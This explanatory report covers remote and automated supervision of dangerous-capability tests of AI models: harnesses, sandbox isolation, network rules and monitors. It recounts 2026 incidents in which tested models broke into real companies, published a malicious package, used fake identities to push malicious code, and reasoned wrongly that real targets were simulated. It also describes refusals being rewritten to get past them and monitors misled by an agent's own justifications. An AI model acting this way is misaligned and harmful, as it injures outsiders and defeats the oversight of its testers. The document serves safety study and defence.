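# Remote and automated supervision of dangerous AI capability evaluations

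## What is tested, who is exposed, and three ways to supervise

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, making a biological weapon or manipulating people. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests, often before a model's release, to decide what precautions the model needs. Testers now often supervise the tests remotely or leave the supervision to software, partly because the tests carry hazards of their own and partly because the number of tests has grown so large.

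*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the aim more exactly as finding out whether a system is approaching, or has passed, a capability threshold that unlocks severe harm. Testers can rarely check this directly. Letting an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a chatbot's help would be too dangerous, so they use proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen, and infer from the results whether the system is near or past the threshold. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates this from alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if its user wants to do harm.

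The list of capabilities that worry testers has changed little. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) named cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, and persuasion and manipulation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers much the same capabilities and cautions that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

Cybersecurity evaluations commonly use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses this format. In biology, uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. CSIS describes one in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. People who can write a protocol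 may not be able to carry it out, and a separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the whole chain of steps. To test persuasion, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, told models to obtain a university student's login credentials with a deceptive email. The student was real and had agreed to take part, and the researchers planned to intercept every email and write the student's replies themselves.

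### The parts of a test, and why testers switch off safeguards

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. The harness is the software around the model that gives it its task and tools, carries out its actions, enforces limits and records the result. The actions take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The transcript consists of the prompts, model outputs, actions and results. A scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. Many tests also have a monitor, a program or model that checks the run for out-of-scope actions, meaning anything the tested model does that the testers did not mean to permit.

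Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Without a serious effort, evaluators cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. One cause is a small budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, raised the budget in its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the top of that range, so a score under such conditions is a lower bound on what the model can do.

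Refusals are another cause, because a model that declines a test task scores zero on it whatever its ability. Developers train models to decline harmful requests and surround them with filters. To measure ability, testers therefore remove these safeguards or work around them. In the phishing run that Kinniment and colleagues describe in detail, the model refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions, and each time a researcher rewrote the refusal as a statement of intent and let the model continue. The researchers wanted to approximate a model without trained refusals, and to learn a little about what malicious actors could do if they became able to retrain one. Testers leave the safeguards on when they are testing the safeguards themselves.

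In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a 2023 interview about the testing she led, Barnes gave two reasons for not relying on a model's refusals. Testers can try far fewer prompts than users will after release, and the model might recognise the test and say whatever will get it released. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it weakens any reassurance that a tester draws from good behaviour alone. Both reasons support suppressing refusals during a test, although one could object that this exaggerates the danger.

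Strong elicitation makes the system under test more hazardous than the product the public will use. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that unexpected capabilities may appear just when testers have relaxed the protections that would otherwise contain them, and that controls designed for a released product may be in the wrong place for a test.

### Four kinds of human exposure

Human exposure occurs when staff, participants or outsiders come into contact with the hazard of a test. Physical exposure is the most familiar kind, but it is probably the least common in AI testing. It arises when an uplift trial includes laboratory work, because someone has to handle the materials. A test made up of on-screen questions and answers involves no physical exposure.

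Hazardous knowledge spreads more easily. Staff who write questions about weapons, or who read the replies of a model without safeguards, learn things that developers try to keep from the public. Test methods can also be hazardous, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that ways of eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. At least one published test has influenced what others built. Auto-GPT was an early program for turning a language model into an agent that pursues goals over many steps. ARC Evals, the team Barnes led at the Alignment Research Center, reported that Auto-GPT's author drew inspiration from a published description of the team's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4. The team thought somebody would soon have built such a program anyway, and pointed to a similar project that had started independently, but it still removed material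 from its own report before publishing.

Testing can also distress the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes the work of red-teamers, who deliberately attack a model to find out where it fails, as a cycle in which they provoke the model into producing disturbing material, document it, judge how harmful it is, and start again. Social media moderators also look at such material all day, but red-teamers role-play with the model and help to create it. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), prolonged exposure may lead to lasting mental health symptoms, changes in personal beliefs and substance abuse, and the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder include repeated exposure to traumatic content at work. Much of this evidence comes from research on moderators and other professions that deal with trauma, so it is better evidence that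 the risk to AI testers is plausible than of how large it is. Participants in persuasion tests face a related exposure, because the model's output is meant to influence them.

The remaining kind is harm to outsiders when an agent acts on real systems. Lu notes that it can reach organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records several that suffered or narrowly avoided such harm in 2026. These outsiders have not agreed to the test and usually do not know it is under way.

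*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that current tests could become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous if testers choose goals unlikely to do substantive harm, use environments where harm is difficult, and leave the agent little to gain from causing harm. This argument depends on the environment really being closed. The paper also concedes that a maximally realistic test with no precautions could cause the harm it was supposed to detect.

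### Direct, remote and automated supervision

Under direct supervision, a person is present at the test and approves or observes each consequential step. Under remote supervision, a person away from the hazard follows the test over a network and can intervene. Under automated supervision, software decides whether to allow, flag or stop a step.

A run involves four decisions that somebody or something has to make. The usual division of labour looks like this:

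| Decision | Direct supervision | Remote supervision | Automated supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | A person starts each run | A person starts each run or a group of runs | A person starts a batch, which then proceeds alone |
| Approving a step | A person approves or observes each consequential step | A person may hold selected steps; the rest go ahead | Software applies rules that people wrote beforehand |
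| Stopping | A person stops the run on the spot | A person stops it over the network, if the connection and their attention hold | Software stops it, or alerts a person |
| Scoring | Usually the person who watched | A person or a program, live or from the transcript | A program or model, with people checking some results |

Many tests mix these arrangements. For instance, a person may approve purchases while software handles everything else. People still make many decisions under automated supervision, but they make them earlier, when they write the rules, or later, when they read the transcripts.

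In laboratory work, whether supervision is direct or remote depends on where the supervisor is. Location matters little for a test that happens entirely on computers, since the sandbox may be in a data centre that no tester ever visits. Supervision of such a test is direct if a person sees each consequential step as it happens or, in the strictest version, must approve each step before the run continues.

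The decision to start a test deserves more attention than it usually gets, because not running the test prevents every kind of exposure. Barnes said in 2023 that her team was forming a safety oversight board and would have to make its case to the board before an experiment. She worried that researchers might misjudge the risk because they were excited to play with the models.

### From approving each action to runs by the tens of thousands

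ARC Evals, which later became the independent organisation METR, used the strict version of direct supervision in its early tests. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each twelve tasks. The tasks were relevant to whether an AI system could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. They ranged from finding a password in a file system to the phishing attack, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

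At each step, the model could first write out its reasoning, and then named the action it wanted to take. In many cases, when the action would have effects beyond the model's own reasoning, a human overseer reviewed it before the harness executed it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that served as the agent's workspace. The harness then added the action and its outcome to the model's prompt. Overseers approved every action during web browsing. Elsewhere they sometimes let several steps run at a time, especially when the agent's work was routine or low-risk, so supervision was already selective with only 48 runs and people assigned to watch them.

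The overseers had instructions to stop a run if the agent was about to interact with a non-consenting person or do anything else unethical or illegal. When the researchers wanted to study such an activity, the overseer simulated the other person's response. Overseers also repaired faults in the tools. In one run, a bug in the browsing software would have stopped the agent from typing into a page, so the overseer scrolled the page to make the action work. Without a person there, the bug could have been mistaken for a failure of the model. At the end of the run, a person classified it as complete, partially complete or not complete, using criteria written for that task.

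An earlier episode shows that having a person in the loop does not by itself protect outsiders. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes a test in which GPT-4 was to hire a human through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to help with an account that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to tell people from programs. The team had no browsing software yet, so a researcher did all the clicking and typing on the model's instructions. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 wrote a reply denying it and claiming a vision impairment, and the researcher relayed it. Even with the closest possible supervision, the worker was still deceived, because the test did not have the later rule about non-consenting people. The supervision also affected the measurement in both directions. The researcher gave the model a hint when it got stuck, and the last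 puzzle expired before the answer arrived, plausibly because the human relay was so slow.

The later rule also had a limit, because it relied on the approver understanding each step. ARC Evals acknowledged that a sufficiently aware agent might take harmful actions that looked innocent to the person approving them. It considered its own agents too weak to hide anything effectively, but thought this might change.

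The human work involved pushed in the same direction. An example protocol that the team published in 2024 under its new name, METR, lists the human oversight a test requires as one of the practical limits on realistic testing. Results varied widely when the same agent repeated the same task, so a reliable score requires many runs. The protocol still called for someone to read the transcript of every run that scored below the maximum, though it noted that software might later do some of the checking.

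The figures from 2026 are much larger. Anthropic searched back through 141,006 runs from its cybersecurity evaluations in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside organisations. Watching each run for just ten minutes would have taken one person some 23,500 hours, or nearly twelve years of full-time work. People could not have approved every action at that scale, so software had to do most of the watching.

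Whether taking people out of a test removes the hazard or moves it to someone else probably depends on the kind of exposure. If a trial replaces bench work with written answers, participants no longer handle hazardous materials, but the trial measures something different. Hazardous instructions and disturbing content remain in the transcript, so whoever scores or reviews it is still exposed to them. When an agent can reach real systems, a person who approves each action also protects people outside the test. Without that person, those people depend on the sandbox and the monitor.

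## How an automated test runs and what the model can reach

When no person approves each action, the software around the model determines what the model can access. Two related examples are Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Hawk, METR's system for running large batches of Inspect tests on a cluster of machines.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a small company's network. They write a task file with the instructions, a description of the machines to simulate, and a scoring rule. Someone then chooses the model and the level of isolation and starts a batch of attempts. Hawk builds a new sandbox with its own disk and network settings before each attempt and destroys it afterwards, so nothing left there can affect the next one.

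The prompt gives the model a role, a goal and usually some limits. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which UK AISI instructed agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve the hidden data (the "flag"). UK AISI listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope.

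A program that METR calls the runner sends the prompt to the model, which normally runs on its developer's servers. The model replies with text. If the reply contains a request to run a command, the runner passes the command into the sandbox, collects the result (such as a list of files or an error message), adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. An advanced test can take hundreds of these turns.

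The model therefore never acts on a machine directly. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, and everything that happens inside starts with one of those commands. If the commands ran in the same place as the harness, the agent would have access to the harness's files and credentials (passwords and access keys). Hawk does not allow that arrangement at any level of isolation. However, UK AISI expects that agents may one day try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and says it is considering how to prevent this.

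The run ends when the model submits an answer, when it reaches a limit on time or tokens, or when someone stops it. Testers choose the limits, and a tight limit lowers the score, as UK AISI found when it raised its token budgets. For a capture-the-flag task, the scorer may only need to compare the submitted text with the real flag. METR advises testers to keep the scorer and any reference solution in a separate part of the sandbox that has no network connection and that the harness can reach but the agent cannot. After scoring, the harness writes the transcript and the score to a log.

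This loop can run without a person, and no step in it checks what a command is for. A program that only passes commands along will pass along an attack on a stranger's website just as it would an attack on the practice target. METR's *Isolation Levels* states, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." For high-risk runs, METR recommends adding a person who reviews the agent's actions live and can end the run.

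### Privileges, the host machine and the network

Testers have to make several separate choices about isolation, including what a program may do inside the sandbox (its privileges). On Linux, the operating system that most sandboxes use, testers can let an agent use root, the most powerful account, while removing most of that account's powers.

Another choice is how to isolate the sandbox from its host, the physical machine it runs on. Many sandboxes are containers, which separate programs from one another but share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine. A hardened runtime puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel, either as an ordinary program or inside a small virtual machine. Inspect supports simple containers, larger groups of containers, and full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

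Testers also decide which other computers the sandbox can contact. UK AISI treats the host and the network as separate axes of isolation and adds a third for tooling, which covers the tools a model may use and whether it may execute code. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host very well but gives outsiders almost no protection.

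Hawk combines these choices into two levels:

| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | The agent usually has root with its ordinary powers, and programs may gain further privileges | Root keeps only a few powers, and programs cannot gain privileges they did not start with |
| Boundary to the host | Usually an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel | A hardened runtime with a separate kernel |
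| Internet | Off, unless the task file asks for it | Off, unless the person who sets up the batch allows it |
| Human participants | Can take part | Cannot log in |

Both levels start with no internet access, so their network rules differ mainly in who can grant it. At standard, a task's author can open a connection in the task file. At strict, only the person configuring the whole batch can do so, and Hawk will not start a task that requests access nobody has granted. This restriction is useful when testers import tasks from many authors without reading every line. Hawk also will not run a strict test with weaker protection if one of the level's controls is unavailable. Standard is the default unless an installation's operators choose otherwise.

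Some tools bypass all of this because they run outside the sandbox. Several model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers. When a model uses such a search tool, the provider's computers contact the internet and return the result with the model's reply. The sandbox's network rules cover only traffic that leaves the sandbox, so even removing its network connection doesn't prevent the search. METR tells testers to treat these tools as network access and to leave them off in high-risk tests unless the test is about them. An installation of Hawk can also be set to reject requests that use them, but only for some strict batches. The rejection message doesn't name the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under test may read the message.

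### How isolation changes the score

METR says most tasks run unchanged at strict, but the exceptions could matter, particularly for cyber tests. On one of the hardened runtimes that strict can use, older 32-bit programs do not run, web browsers fail unless someone switches off their built-in protection, and a debugger, which lets a user inspect a program as it runs, works only on programs it started. People looking for security flaws commonly use debuggers. A model that fails a task because its debugger did not work may score zero, just like a model that did not know what to do.

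Closer supervision can also slow an agent down. Hawk offers an optional virtual machine called Kata, whose tighter network settings make every program wait until the system has recorded its start. In one measurement on half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another managed about 35 a second under these settings, compared with about 410 under Kata's open setting, which does not make programs wait. With eight loops at once the gap narrowed to 190 against 360, and with 64 it disappeared. The recording delay reduces how much an agent can do before time runs out, especially if the agent tries many small steps in sequence.

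Errors in the network rules can be harder to notice. At the strict setting, the tester's list of permitted sites replaces any list in the task file, and Hawk reports no error when this drops a site the tester forgot to include. The agent's connections to that site then fail during the run. These failures can distort a result, whereas a refusal to start only delays the testers. METR advises testers to start with one small run and check what the sandbox can reach.

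Most of these effects lower scores, which is the more dangerous kind of error when a test informs decisions about safeguards. Scores can also be too high when the test measures whether a model can escape the sandbox. One hardened runtime imitates parts of the operating system that look unprotected from inside, but using them never affects the host. METR therefore tells testers to judge whether the agent reached the host and to ignore findings that only looked dangerous.

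Testers often measure how hard tasks are by asking skilled people to attempt them. In Hawk, these participants log in over a network connection that the strict level does not allow, so their tests run at the standard level even in installations where strict is the default. A person may therefore have working tools and a connection that the model lacked. Testers can put participants behind a hardened runtime at standard, which reproduces strict's boundary to the host but keeps standard's looser rules on privileges and networking. They can also run the models at standard, which makes the comparison fairer but the test less secure. The difference is probably small for the many tasks that behave identically at both levels, but anyone claiming that a model is slower or weaker than human experts should specify the conditions for each.

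### The Irregular misconfiguration

These settings protect outsiders only if they are set the way the testers believe. In 2026, models from four developers reached the open internet during tests at Irregular and broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular is an Israeli company that evaluates models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on a scenario that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database without permission. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check such names against existing companies and websites, but they missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulation. The model stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful it targeted the real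 domain and reached it because the environment had internet access.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that the models were told in their instructions that there was no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account, covering three incidents in six runs. In four of the runs, the simulated target happened to share its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online, took credentials, and accessed a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

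In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry that programmers install Python code from. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

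The testers' automated supervision did not detect any of this at the time. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that accompany its released products. It writes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the fault sooner. PyPI's security system removed the malicious package, but only after other computers had installed it. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, when it searched its old transcripts. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

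On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's. The model exploited a basic weakness and used credentials it had found to operate the site. In early August, Meta disclosed a similar breach. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

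In September, Google confirmed three incidents from May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and in the other two cases used credentials it found in a public repository. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google said the model stopped each time after identifying the service as real, but by then it had already broken in.

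The reason the connection was open is still somewhat unclear. Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally. Anthropic refers to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its partner. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that were "typically internet-enabled". These accounts would be consistent if Irregular's environments often had a connection and the developers assumed that theirs did not, but neither side has said so.

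The number of incidents is also in dispute. Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to a single scenario and says they are "not materially separate incidents", but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Irregular gave no total count. It also quoted the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who complained that the report contained a lot of "marketing spin". The developers' accounts add up to eight breached organisations, but the actual number may be lower because several developers' models attacked the same domain.

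Irregular reports that the problem occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a spot check would probably have missed it. This rate is a weaker measure of how readily models attack real targets. A better measure would count only the runs in which the connection was open and the model had reason to look beyond its assigned target.

### What the models believed about their surroundings

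A capture-the-flag prompt is an instruction to attack, which is acceptable because the target is simulated. A model that wrongly believes a real target is simulated can cause real harm while doing what its testers asked. Here "believes" means only that the model writes this in its reasoning and acts accordingly.

The Mythos 5 run shows how a model can keep believing that it is in a simulation. Early on, the model reasoned that if it was on the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation after all. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. When automated scanners began to install the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. The model had already read in its prompt that there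 was no internet, and practice environments often include realistic details, so a realistic target was little evidence either way.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure. The false belief explains much of what happened, but not all of it. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The internal research model stopped once it worked out that its target had no connection with the challenge. Because this was the newest of the three models, Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish one.

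The same belief also makes the test results less reliable. The flag was in the simulation, so a model that spent its turns on a real website could not find it there, and a low score would partly reflect the faulty environment. Success against the real site was not informative either, because, according to Irregular, the domain lacked common protections and most leading models found it easy to exploit. Other runs may have been affected without any break-in, if a model used the connection to look things up in a test that everyone thought was closed. Affected scores can be discarded only if someone can identify the runs exposed to the fault. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers such a fault months later can tell its customers which of their runs were exposed.

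The runs are also poor evidence of how a model would treat a real company it knew to be real. Telling a model that everything is simulated helps elicitation but removes a reason for the model to hold back if the isolation fails. Anthropic suggests that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the models from going online. That may be optimistic. In UK AISI's July 2026 test, the prompt listed the permitted networks but did not explain how agents could use the internet, and agents still went out of scope.

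### Should tests have internet access?

Security specialists have traditionally kept dangerous software in sealed sandboxes. Since the incidents, some have argued for giving tests more contact with the outside world. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, believes testers are obliged to find out what models can do, and that this means getting as close as possible to the threat they are trying to measure. Real attackers use the internet to find tools and study their targets. If a sealed test makes a model look harmless, its developer may release it with weak safeguards, and attackers with internet access will then discover what the test missed. Their attacks would also harm outsiders, possibly many more than the incidents did.

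Testers can recover some of this realism by putting tools and data into the sandbox beforehand. But they can only include what they expect the model to need, which UK AISI says is hard to predict. In its July test, UK AISI gave agents internet access so that they could find their own tools. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, but gives no figure for how far a sealed test understates a model's ability. Without such figures, it is hard to judge how much risk the extra realism is worth.

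In October 2026, 463 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking organisations to begin by air gapping models capable of cyberattacks (isolating them from outside networks). The signatories would allow more access once an international body had standardised safer ways to provide it. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe* quotes the letter.

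Their best argument comes from the incidents, in which the break-ins were rare, came late in long runs, and were hidden in logs already full of attacks the testers had asked for. A sandbox that really has no outside connection protects outsiders even if the monitor misses something, the prompt is badly worded, or the model misjudges where it is.

The Irregular cases are weaker evidence against controlled access than they may appear, because nobody was controlling the access. OpenAI says the tests were meant to be isolated. The cases show that a test can be connected when its users believe it is isolated, and a policy of air gapping would not by itself have corrected that belief. UK AISI's test is a bigger problem for Lahav's side, because the connection was intentional and agents still acted outside their scope.

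Yann LeCun, who did not sign the letter, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They disagree with LeCun about whether testers can make their engineering reliable enough, over many thousands of runs and with increasingly capable models, to risk a connection at all.

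Guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 takes a middle course. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises it, operators should restrict agents to a strict list of permitted destinations, route the traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find misconfigurations often. Hawk's strict level can already limit a sandbox to named sites. A tester might reasonably permit PyPI so that an agent can install ordinary software, but a rule that allowed uploads as well as downloads would have left open the route used in the Mythos 5 incident.

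The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want operators to confirm, before restarting agents after an incident, that the lists of permitted destinations, the logging and the shutdown mechanisms work. If Irregular or its customers had tested the sandbox before the first run by trying to open an outside website from inside it, they would probably have found the fault in April or earlier.

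## Software that watches a test and stops it

In UK AISI's July 2026 test, the sandbox held, but the agents misused an internet connection that the testers had deliberately given them. When a test has such a connection, outsiders depend heavily on the monitor for protection. The monitor can block an action before the harness carries it out, and only this prevents the first harmful action. It can also stop a run under way, which limits how many harmful actions follow, or raise an alert for someone to read afterwards, which has no effect until somebody responds.

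### Rules, network alarms and model reviewers

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) describes an open-source example that the security engineer Niels Provos is developing for AI assistants rather than for tests. The agent sends each request to a separate program, which allows it, denies it or passes it to a person. The program first applies rules that are the same for every user. These block requests to touch the program's own rules or logs, allow work confined to the sandbox, and block unrecognised tools. The program then checks each part of the request against rules that a language model has translated from the user's plain-English instructions. If the results conflict, the program applies the strictest one.

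Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and they can block an action before it happens. They work best when the agent must make requests in a set format, such as "send this file to this address". Cyber tests usually give the agent a command line, where a single request can start a script of any length. A rule can check which machine the script contacts, but a rule about what the script will do there is much harder to write.

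A network alarm monitors the traffic that leaves the sandbox. It can cover every test on the same system, and an agent cannot prevent an alert by giving a plausible explanation. But because most internet traffic is encrypted, the alarm usually records only the destination, amount and timing of the data. It also tends to report connections after they happen, although a gateway can use the same information to block a connection beforehand.

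The third kind of monitor is a model that reads what the agent does. OpenAI described a system of this kind in October 2026, after its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer consists of activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI accepts some false alarms at this stage to miss less. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reads the longer history, looks up what the test was for and can run code to check the evidence. Serious cases go to human responders.

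Outside testers usually cannot use activation probes, since the model runs on its developer's servers, but they can use a reviewer model. A reviewer that checks at the end of a turn can stop the run, but cannot block anything the agent did during that turn. For training runs of its leading models, OpenAI has the reviewer check at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

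### The UK AISI incident of 25–28 July 2026

UK AISI ran a challenge 122 times across seven models to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, with one it already used. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. UK AISI had general security monitoring on its systems but no monitor built for this evaluation.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had no recorded out-of-scope actions in a combined 44 runs, but this is only mildly reassuring, because models that misbehaved in 5% of runs would still produce 44 clean runs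 about one time in ten.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public offers of collaboration, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The ten runs are therefore not independent, and they provide less evidence about how often this would happen elsewhere than ten separate cases would.

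The out-of-scope actions began on 25 July, and the alarm came on the morning of 28 July. For two to three and a half days, agents acted against people outside the test without the institute noticing.

The security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code submission. Within an hour of the alert, UK AISI declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations, ended every run and isolated the machines. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that later that day UK AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all the runs with software and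 by hand to find out what else had happened.

Containment within an hour is a good response, but that hour was only about 2% of the time between the first out-of-scope action and the end of the runs. The alarm also depended on an unusual feature of the traffic, the use of Tor. An agent that deceived the same people over an ordinary connection might not have set it off.

Until the activity was detected, outsiders had to protect themselves. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

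Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, who sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure in this incident and those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, called the experiment good science and reasonable practice but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start. UK AISI largely accepts this. It had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

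### Why the monitor needs to know the test's scope

In a cyber test, a program that tries to break into other machines is doing what the testers asked, though the same behavior would justify an alarm on an ordinary office network. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." A monitor that worked from a list of dangerous acts would flag almost every successful run, and if it could also stop runs, it would prevent the test from measuring anything.

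Whether an action is permitted depends mostly on its target and purpose. The monitor therefore needs a description of the test's scope, including which machines the agent may attack, which sites it may contact and for what purpose, and whether it may create accounts, publish files or write to people.

The July test shows how detailed this scope has to be. The agent submitted its malicious code to GitHub, which is also an ordinary place to download security tools. A list of permitted sites might well have included GitHub, and a network alarm would have registered a connection to it whether the agent was downloading a tool or submitting code. To tell these apart, a monitor would have needed a scope that allowed agents to download software from the site but not to submit code to other people's projects.

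The agents' instructions did not include this rule, so a monitor relying on those instructions would have had to guess it. UK AISI says it was not previously clear that models with alignment training needed to be told the rule.

How the scope identifies the target also matters. In the Irregular incidents, a monitor given only the fictional target's name could have approved the attack on its real namesake. The simulated target's network addresses would have let the monitor tell the two apart.

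A reviewer model can interpret a scope more flexibly than a fixed rule can, but the agent's explanation of its actions may mislead it. UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original test in simulation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. The attack rate did not fall when they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation.

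Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its reasoning often concluded on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated, but the researchers never saw it give an incorrect justification for treating a target as real. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications for treating targets as simulated could make monitoring harder. A reviewer that takes this reasoning at face value will conclude that no real people are involved, so it has to check the target independently.

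The findings also suggest that if a model can recognise the harm when asked directly, a separate copy with no task to finish might be a better monitor than the agent's own reasoning would lead testers to expect. Testers would have to try this before relying on it, because a monitor given a misleading summary may still give the wrong answer.

### False alarms when real cases are rare

Suppose testers do 100,000 runs and five contain an out-of-scope action, which is close to the rate Anthropic found when it searched its old cyber tests. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of these, or 4.5 on average. The number of false alerts then depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags.

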